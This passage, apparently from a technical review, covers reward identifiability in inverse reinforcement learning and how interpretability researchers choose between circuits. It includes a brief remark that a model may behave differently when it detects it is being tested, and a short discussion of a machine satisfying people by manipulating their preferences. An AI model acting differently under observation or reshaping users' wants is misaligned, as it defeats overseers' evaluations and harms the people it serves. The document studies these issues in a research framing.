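| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | It hates what it does and always does it |

The argument has two steps. Any compatible pair yields the policy if we apply the planner to the reward, which takes only a short instruction, so

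K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

for some small a. Conversely, anyone who has a program for the policy can build each absurd pair from it with a few more instructions. The complexity of an absurd pair is therefore at most K(π) + b for some small b, and so at most K(p, R) + a + b. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. If the two conversions take 200 bits between them, each absurd pair is within 200 bits of the minimum, even if the policy takes billions of bits to describe.

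A related construction reverses the goal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its input and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If the planner-reward pair (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), and flipping the signs again recovers the original pair. The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most the length of the short instruction for flipping signs. For example, the same student can be described as wanting to pass an exam but procrastinating, or as wanting to fail but continuing to study because their planner mostly works against what they want.

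Control engineers often write the same pair of programs when they describe an agent as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, which reverses the sign of the function. The new function describes the same goal if we read it as a cost, but the opposite goal if we read it as a reward. Neither program specifies which reading is intended, so we can't infer it from their lengths.

### What the argument needs

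Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the language. One could design a language in which the pair we consider correct is written as the single symbol "0" and every other pair is very long. They rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions above take at most c bits for some small c. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Even in a reasonable language, the 2^(−K) prior turns small differences in complexity into large differences in probability. A pair that is ten bits shorter than its negation is 1,024 times as probable. But small changes to the language, such as whether its built-in search command maximises or minimises, can reverse a difference of that size, so the prior could strongly favour one pair for an arbitrary reason.

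The claim that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones is much less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition would therefore contain information that the policy lacks.

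The correct pair of planner and reward can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. If people's behaviour comes from a planner acting on a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may compute both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this is that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences and biases from behaviour, and they accept that this isn't a proof.

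The argument may also prove too much. We could similarly divide the history of the universe into an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity when they look for laws. However, physicists can set up many different initial conditions and check whether the same law holds, whereas nobody can install a new reward in a person and watch the old planner work on it. The objection also applies only to the three absurd pairs, so the negated pair would still be about as simple as the correct one.

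Other measures of simplicity don't make the method work. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner just runs the policy and so takes hardly any extra time. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't exclude all three absurd pairs, because each has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest, since such a pair can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

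### Assumptions that could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, the correct planner-reward pair may have a short description for someone who already has a good model of human beings. Simplicity could then favour that pair, but only because the background information includes the normative assumptions.

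These assumptions matter in cases of manipulation. Suppose an advertiser or a drug changes what someone does. One compatible pair of planner and reward describes a rational person whose reward now includes the new behaviour. Another describes a person whose reward is unchanged but whose planner no longer serves it. A machine that accepts the first description can satisfy people by making them easier to please, while a machine that accepts the second would count that change as a harm.

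If the observer knows the planner, the only ambiguity left is the kind that Skalse and Abate, among others, have characterized. A known bias can even help the observer infer the rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who can choose between rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their choice shows which one is larger, but only to an observer who already knows that the person is an optimist.

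A weaker approach is to assume that the planner is close to noisily rational and learn the details from behaviour. This excludes the anti-greedy planner but allows for ordinary biases. Skalse and Abate report that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant difficulties in a 2019 experiment.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and taking an answer as sincere is another assumption. Looking at how a person reaches a decision does provide new evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls instead of folding in the last round of a poker game with Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

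If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this exceeds one half. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's manner and call when it is below one half. The two versions would suggest opposite goals. But we would also have to know what the variables represent. If the number in the second version were Bob's chance of winning, the same code would mean that Alice wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. To read a person's algorithm, we would have to solve that problem for brain states.

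### Simple rewards

Most IRL methods assume a planner, then use simplicity or something like it to choose among the rewards that remain. Ng and Russell's margin criterion favours the reward under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. They also suggested subtracting a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, because they considered small rewards simpler.

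In the corridor, let x be the score for the left room and y the score for the right, both between −1 and 1. The two criteria together maximise

(x − y) − λ(|x| + |y|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is below 1, the answer is x = 1 and y = −1, an agent that likes the left room and dislikes the right. If λ is above 1, both scores are zero. At exactly 1, liking the left room (1, 0), disliking the right room (0, −1), doing both and caring about neither all tie. Choosing the reward with the fewest nonzero scores that still gives the agent a preference leaves (1, 0) and (0, −1) tied. The method does guarantee a reward that makes the observed policy optimal, provided the agent is a perfect optimiser. The further claim that it is the agent's own reward would require real rewards to have large margins and few nonzero entries.

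Maximum-entropy IRL assumes an agent that chooses noisily. The method picks the most random probability distribution over runs that matches the demonstrations in certain average features, such as distance travelled. This amounts to choosing a reward that maximises the demonstrations' probability under the noisy model. The criterion determines which behaviour to predict, but it doesn't choose among rewards that produce the same behaviour. For example, if an agent chooses the left of two rooms four times in five, the left room must score log 4 ≈ 1.39 points more than the right one, but the scores could be 1.39 and 0, or 0 and −1.39.

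The ambiguity is worse if the agent's reward can change over time, because the value function can then take arbitrary values at every step before the deadline. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes two simplicity assumptions for this case. One is that the reward rarely changes. The other is that it is always a weighted sum of a few features, whose weights may change at every step.

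For rare changes, their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain, marks a change there and repeats the process on what is left. Making each stretch as long as possible never leads to extra changes later, because potential shaping can adjust the values at the end of an earlier stretch to whatever the next stretch requires. Adding the same shaping terms throughout the earlier stretch keeps its reward constant. Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time.

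The guarantee assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. In tests on a 25-square grid with 50 steps and five reward changes, the algorithm found all five changes when given either the exact policy or eight million demonstrations. With one million demonstrations it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. When the data are less precise, a simpler reward fits within the margin of error, so the method underestimates how often the agent's preferences change.

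For rewards built from features, Shehab and colleagues put the rewards for successive steps side by side in a matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of features that can produce them. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, a standard substitute that doesn't always give the lowest rank. The matrix doesn't determine a unique set of features. If a reward is a mixture of "being at home" and "being at water", it is also a mixture of the sum and the difference of these two. Shehab and colleagues had to align their features with the true ones before comparing them, which is impossible when the true features are unknown.

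When the researchers blocked some of the grid's passages, a policy based on their inferred reward predicted the agent's new behaviour almost as well as one based on the true reward, with log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.250 (closer to zero is better). Reusing the agent's old policy gave −1.285, and maximum-entropy IRL gave −1.324, though that version assumed a constant reward. These results are encouraging evidence for the low-rank assumption, but the researchers had made the assumption true in this case by building the agent's reward from two features.

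### Simple explanations of networks

Researchers often require circuits to be minimal, which means that for each component v, there must be some set K of the other components such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone. This condition can detect a backup, which matters only after other parts are missing. But minimality only rules out idle parts, and a network can have many minimal circuits.

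Choosing the smallest circuit of all would leave fewer candidates, but it can favour one that relies on a shortcut. The three-edge subgraph of GPT-2 is far smaller than its rivals, but it probably answers by a crude form of counting that the intact model doesn't use. Size also doesn't distinguish between interpretations of the same circuit. In the XOR network where either of two neurons can be interpreted as NAND and the other as NOR, both interpretations have the same number of gates and wires.

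*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: parsimony, the number of entities it involves; conciseness, its description length; and Kolmogorov complexity. These can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder represents an activation with 10 features from a list of 1,024, while another uses 6 from a list of about a million. The second is more parsimonious but less concise. Identifying a feature takes 10 bits in the short list and 20 in the long one, so identifying all the active features takes 100 bits for the first autoencoder and 120 for the second.

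Autoencoders are usually trained to use few active features at a time, which encourages ever longer lists of features, with one broad feature split into many narrow ones. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, scoring autoencoders by description length instead avoids unwanted splitting, gives a principled way to choose the number of features, and makes the explanation unique. The uniqueness claim is the hardest to accept in general, because if activations are spread evenly in all directions across a plane, every pair of perpendicular features describes them in the same number of bits.

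The same idea can apply to a network's weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as an early attempt to treat explanation as compression, splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. It looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. This ties the explanation to the weights, but researchers still have to decide what makes a component simple and how to trade simplicity against the number of components used.

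Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity should be one of several explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give most weight to three when choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that weren't available when someone devised it. An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits can't improve

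log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity. This penalises anyone who rescues a failing explanation by adding exceptions. An explanation should also connect many observations and appeal to general laws where it can.

Two published explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task motivate the framework. Both seem valid, but they propose incompatible mechanisms. The virtues can help in such cases if the explanations differ in what they predict or how much they cover. They don't help with the XOR network, because its two readings are equally simple and make the same predictions. Each reading is also hard to vary, since relabelling only one of the network's two neurons makes the explanation fail, while relabelling both gives the other reading.

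Some researchers consider compact proofs the most promising approach. They turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, and prefer explanations that guarantee higher accuracy with less computation. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but takes a great deal of computation and explains nothing. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing which calculations are unnecessary. This gives researchers a reason to value simplicity that doesn't depend on taste, though nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Two different explanations could also give equally good proofs, because the proofs only establish how well the network performs.

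### Does training favour simple functions?

Simplicity is evidence of truth if training favours simple solutions, and a good deal of evidence suggests that it does. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews studies which found that simple functions correspond to an unusually large share of a network's possible weight settings, and that networks learn roughly linear functions before more complex ones. The tendency isn't universal, since researchers have designed activation functions that reverse it. Transformers also favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn the right rule from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

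One theoretical explanation concerns weight decay, a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of the weights' absolute values among networks that compute a function f. Musat proves that

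N(f)/δ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

with the ratio of the two sides approaching 1 as K(f) grows. If every nonzero weight has size δ, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights. Specifying where each one sits in a large network takes about log₂ K(f) bits, so a program of K(f) bits fits into about K(f)/log₂ K(f) weights.

The theorem applies only to networks that can run any program, and only to the best possible setting of the weights. It doesn't establish that training finds this setting. Musat also studied ever larger networks with weights drawn independently at random, and found no support for a general preference for short programs. Either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare, or almost none of the networks ever produce output.

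What is simple for a network may not be simple for the person studying it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures a function's complexity by its highest-order derivatives. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) measures it by how far the network's output departs from a straight line between data points, and notes that description length is hard to measure for neural networks. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether the low complexity that networks favour corresponds to low complexity in a symbolic language.

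Parity shows how much these measures can differ. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This function is simple when measured by program length, because it fits in one line of code, but as complex as possible when measured by sensitivity, because changing any single bit changes the answer. A network may therefore not have learned the rule with the shortest program, even if training strongly favours another kind of simplicity.

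A bias towards simple functions also can't settle most of the ties in this field, because the rival hypotheses describe the same function. All planner-reward pairs that fit a policy produce that policy, and two readings of an XOR network both describe a network that computes XOR. To choose between them, we would need evidence that training favours one way of computing the function over another. A preference for small weights could provide such evidence, but it needn't favour mechanisms that people find simple. To show how small the weights can be, Musat constructs a network that stores a compressed program in the positions of its nonzero weights and runs it on a simulated universal computer. Its weights are close to the smallest possible, but someone looking for a circuit would find mainly the machinery for reading and running the program.

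## Choosing what stays the same across environments and inputs

Another way to choose among hypotheses is to change the conditions and keep whichever hypothesis still holds without adjustment. In the corridor, starting the agent from the far end rules out the turning habit if the agent still goes to its usual room. Unlike a preference for simplicity, this principle requires new evidence. The same reward should explain an agent's behaviour in every environment, and the same circuit should perform a task on every kind of input. How far this narrows the choice depends on what the observer assumes stays the same.

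### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour can fail to determine a reward. One is representational, meaning that some rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. For the agents they consider, which are rewarded for arriving in a state and always act optimally, two rewards are equivalent in this sense exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. We can therefore rescale any reward that isn't constant to run from 0 to 1, turning (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), without changing the optimal behaviour in any environment.

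No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the reward only when the agent isn't indifferent.

The other reason is experimental, in that two rewards predict the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but not in all environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls distinguishes these hypotheses. In one rearranged maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. This also gives a rough measure of y's value. If the discount rate is 0.8 and the other squares have no reward, an agent 11 steps from x and 4 steps from y will settle at y only if y's reward is more than 0.8⁷,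 or about 21%, of x's.

An experimenter who could build any environment would need very few of them to determine an agent's rewards. With 100 states, the experimenter can pair them up and let the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, so seven rounds are enough to find it, and seven more find the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α, so the choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than that. The experimenter adjusts α for each state to halve the range of possible rewards in each round. Testing all the states at once, ten rounds are enough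 to determine every reward to within a thousandth.

Real experimenters can usually change only a few things, such as the walls of a maze. For this case, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated 100-square mazes with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

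### Two environments or two discount rates

Fewer environments are enough if the agent chooses noisily, since its choices then reveal more about its reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two entropy-regularised agents share a reward but have sufficiently different environments or discount rates, their policies determine the reward up to a constant.

The proof uses the earlier formula, which gives the reward in terms of the policy and an unknown value function v. The second agent provides another formula for the same reward, with its own policy π̃, transition probabilities T̃, discount rate γ̃ and value function ṽ. Setting the two equal gives

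λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s) = λ log π̃(a|s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s).

Each action in each state gives one such equation. With n states, the unknowns are the n values of v and the n values of ṽ. The equations always leave one degree of freedom, a constant added to the reward, but they may remove all the others.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test a computer can run. The test puts the coefficients of the unknowns in a matrix, with one row per equation, and calculates the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent rows. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

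The two-state example passes this test. Its agent has a discount rate of 0.5, moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. In the second environment, "move" in A leads back to A. The coefficients are below. The signs of the last two columns don't affect the rank.

| Equation for | v(A) | v(B) | ṽ(A) | ṽ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Move from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
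| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move from B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The last row is twice the third minus the first, and the other three are independent. So the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1.

Suppose the observer sees the agent choose "move" in A about 60% of the time in the second environment. Both actions there have the same future, so the gap between their rewards must be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. From the first environment, we know that this gap is log 4 − 0.5 × [v(B) − v(A)], and log 4 is about 1.4. So v(B) − v(A) is about 2, which picks out the reward in the second row of the earlier table, up to a constant. The redundant equation provides a check, since it implies that the agent must now stay in B with probability 0.88. If it doesn't, no single reward of this kind explains its behaviour in both environments.

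Changing only the discount rate can also work, because a more patient agent gives more weight to where an action leads. Rolland and colleagues show that this works in exactly those environments where a single agent's policy would be enough if the reward were known to depend only on the state. It therefore fails if the environment forces the agent to alternate between two groups of states.

Rolland and colleagues simulated two agents in 100-square grids that differed in how often a move led to the wrong square, and recovered the reward up to a constant. They also recovered it when only the discount rate differed.

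The environments must differ enough for the difference to show in the data. If "move" in A led back to A only once in a hundred times, an agent with v(B) − v(A) = 2 would choose "move" with probability 0.799, while one that valued A and B equally would choose it with probability 0.800. The matrix still has the required rank, but distinguishing the two agents would take hundreds of thousands of observations. It also matters which environment the feedback comes from. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Feedback from one layout yields a reward that works in both, while feedback from the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

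Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe an agent in. If an agent can't influence the weather, a bonus for sunny days never affects its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. But such a bonus doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues also prove that observations from two environments are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third wouldn't narrow down the reward any further.

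They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The behaviour of four agents who faced different distributions of wind was enough to predict the best policy under new distributions, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Two agents' behaviour was still enough to predict what a third would do when the firm's productivity was much more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, they could recover it exactly.

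### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the state and the action. In a single environment, this assumption doesn't exclude rewards for reaching a particular state, because we can replace such a reward with its average over the states an action may lead to. But that average depends on the environment. For example, if an agent is rewarded for entering state B, choosing "move" in state A earns the reward in the original environment but not in one where the move leads back to A.

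Suppose the reward may depend on the whole transition. The original environment then provides evidence about the reward for moving from A and arriving in B, while the second provides evidence about a separate reward, the one for moving from A and arriving back in A. The agent's 60% choice shows only that this second reward is about 0.4 higher than the reward for staying, and it no longer determines v(B) − v(A).

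More environments wouldn't help, because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate define shaping in terms of the discount rate, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward among an action's possible destinations, in terms of the transition probabilities. Changing the transition probabilities can therefore expose redistribution but not shaping. A change in the discount rate can expose shaping, as it did in the example of the walk to the exit, but it can't expose redistribution, so an observer who allows for both transformations needs to vary the discount rate as well as the transition probabilities.

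This remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do in a new environment if its discount rate stays the same, because all the shaped rewards lead to the same prediction. In Amin and Singh's terms, shaping is then a difference of representation. It wasn't one in their own analysis, because they considered only rewards for arriving in a state, and adding a shaping term to such a reward generally makes it depend on where the agent came from as well. Which ambiguities count as representational therefore depends on which rewards the observer considers. Someone who wants to know whether the agent values being in B or gets a reward for each step towards it may see this as more than a difference of notation.

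### Rewards that depend only on the state

With a stronger assumption, a single environment can be enough. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) look for rewards that remain valid when the dynamics change. They call a learned reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in that set.

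Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two networks against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, tries to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrations. The discriminator scores each transition with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the inferred reward and h accounts for any shaping. Fu and colleagues consider a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state. They prove that the best g is then the true reward plus a constant, and the best h is the value function plus a constant.

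The proof also needs a condition on the environment. Two state-only rewards that fit the same policy can differ only by a shaping term. Since neither reward depends on the action, the potential must be the same in all the states that the agent could reach next from any given state. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If a chain of links connects every pair of states, the potential is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant. An environment that forces the agent to alternate between two groups of states fails this condition, because no link connects the groups.

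Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues don't state precisely what role the agent's actions play. If the agent has only one action, random transitions can still link all the states, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. Different actions must therefore be able to reach the linked states. Cao and colleagues prove that the corrected condition is necessary and sufficient in deterministic environments. In random environments, their result also requires each state to have enough actions with independent effects.

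Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong as worded, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state without changing the optimal policy under any dynamics.

In experiments, the state-only version transferred better than the alternatives. In one maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right during the test. Only agents trained using AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Methods that let the reward depend on the action had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. In another test, the researchers trained on a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards and scored 130. An earlier adversarial method scored about −45, and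 reusing a policy that imitated the original robot scored −59. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the inferred reward was useful but much less effective than the true one.

The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. In a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on the action and 892 when it couldn't. In the two-state example, observing 60% in the second environment would refute the state-only reward, which predicts 50%. An observer who assumes a state-only reward may be able to choose one from a single environment, but needs a second to test that assumption.

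### Circuits for common and rare words

For circuits, the equivalent of a new environment is a new kind of input. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. Each prompt in their task contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the correct next word is the target. All the words in a prompt have similar frequencies in the model's training data, so the researchers could vary the frequency without changing the copying rule.

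They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each of these five conditions, they generated three fresh sets of prompts and ran the ACDC search on each set, which produced 75 circuits across five Pythia models. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The accuracy columns include the control condition.

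| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

A circuit found on words from one band works almost as well on words from the others (last two columns), even though the circuits' structure seems specialised (first two columns). In every model, circuits from the same band share reliably more edges, in the statistical sense, than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words are also bigger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and performance phantom specialisation.

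Circuits transferred less well from common words to rare ones than the other way around. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached 72% on the rare ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are bigger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. When they repeated the study on a grammatical task, where circuits for rare words weren't consistently bigger, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

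The circuits also share a common core, but how much accuracy it recovers depends on how one defines it. Edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions recover 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appear in at least three of the five recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers attribute this difference to larger models having more redundant routes, with ACDC keeping different ones on different runs. A useful edge can be missing from one or two circuits, which excludes it from the core defined by all five.

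Attention heads known to be involved in copying are concentrated in the strict core. Some of these heads record which word came before the current one. Others, called induction heads, use this record to find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy the word that followed it. Their concentration in the core is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the edge counts alone, because it identifies what the shared parts do.

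Two of the other tests are less convincing. In one, the researchers added "band-specific" edges to the strict core, and accuracy in other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as in the edges' own band. But in all five models, the gain in the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. The researchers also report that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges may therefore have included everything outside the strict core, much of which several bands share, and this would make the high transfer less surprising.

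The other test swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was at or near the last one in most models. The model may have already found the answer by then, so the test shows that it represents the answer the same way across bands, but not that it computes the answer the same way.

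### Whether the tests could find a real difference

Finding no difference between the bands means little if the method would miss a real one. To test whether it would, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt's earlier words and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse, which confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model.

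The researchers searched for circuits in these six models using the same method as before. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and were almost as accurate on new prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and adding the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when each works only under its own conditions. The researchers note that this doesn't guarantee it would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in pretrained models.

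The grammatical task, choosing "is" or "are" for a subject when a nearer noun has the opposite number, produced another 75 circuits and a similar result. In every model, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band only in the 410-million-parameter model, where it was about two percentage points. This advantage wasn't significant when the researchers used other replacement values for the removed edges, but those tests were less likely to detect it because they left the circuits much less accurate.

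These findings weaken the inference that many circuits mean many mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, three searches on the same band shared only 21% to 27% of their edges, yet circuits from different searches were about equally accurate on one another's prompts. Low overlap can therefore result from arbitrary choices in the search. The findings also suggest comparing Chen and colleagues' 20 subgraphs of GPT-2 by the edges that appear in most of them. Counting only the edges common to all 20 may miss useful ones, although Chen and colleagues' penalty on overlap would lower both counts.

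The results don't establish that there is only one mechanism, despite the paper's title. If a model had two complete copying mechanisms that each worked on both common and rare words, a circuit based on either one would transfer to every band and pass the test. The two-rule experiment doesn't address this case, because its mechanisms perform different functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence directly supports the claims that searches are unstable and that multiple subgraphs are valid, but is only consistent with the model having several independent pathways. Researchers would have to ablate several circuits in the same model to establish that it has such pathways.

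How researchers run a circuit also affects what they find. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the strict core, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. An incomplete circuit can therefore seem to work on every kind of input because the test restores its missing connections.

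### The same agent in each environment

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans can't identify its reward by watching it in more environments, because negating both the planner and the reward gives a pair that fits the agent's behaviour in all of them. Rolland and colleagues extend their results from entropy to a broader class of bonuses for varied behaviour, but the observer still has to know which bonus applies.

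The planner must also stay the same. In the two-state example, suppose the agent has the reward from the first row of the earlier table, which favours "move" in A by 1.39 points and gives no value to being in B. If rewiring the environment makes the agent choose more randomly, raising λ from 1 to 3.6, it will also choose "move" in A about 60% of the time. In this example, an observer could detect the mistake from the choices in B, where the agent stays 60% of the time instead of 88%. But an observer who lets the planner change in any way could explain both figures without changing the reward.

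The agent must also know about the change. If it doesn't realise that "move" now leads back to A, it will keep choosing "move" with probability 0.80, whatever its reward. An observer who assumes the agent has adapted will conclude that v(B) − v(A) is zero, and mistake outdated beliefs for indifference between the two places. The observer therefore has to wait until the agent has learned how the new environment works.

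Finally, the reward must be the same in both environments. Two people in different circumstances may also want different things, and one person's preferences may change over time. A neural network may need further training to learn a new environment, and that training can change the goal the observer is trying to infer. Even without further training, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to the reward behind its behaviour elsewhere.

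## Choosing by intervening inside the network

Editing a network's activations can create conditions that no input would produce. Explanations that predict the same behavior on every input often predict different behavior in those conditions.

### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. The network therefore outputs X, though one copy would have been enough.

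The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both and neither. The usual ablation test sets everything outside the circuit to zero and compares the output with the full network's. When B is zero, the output equals A, which equals X, so A alone passes. B alone passes for the same reason, and so does the circuit containing both. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

Choosing the smallest circuit that passes leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. No preference that treats the two components alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Choosing the smallest circuit also rules out the one with both components, which is the only candidate that describes the whole network.

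Setting the values of single components gives a different result. The ablation test fixes everything outside a circuit at zero, so the circuit implies that changing an outside component has no effect.

| Experiment | Network's output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
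| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both components is right every time. Intervening on A is enough to show this. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, and setting A to 0 when X is 1 rules out the circuit with only A. The first intervention gives A the value it would have on the other input, so it is one of the activation swaps that interchange-intervention accuracy counts. That measure can therefore distinguish circuits that the ablation test can't.

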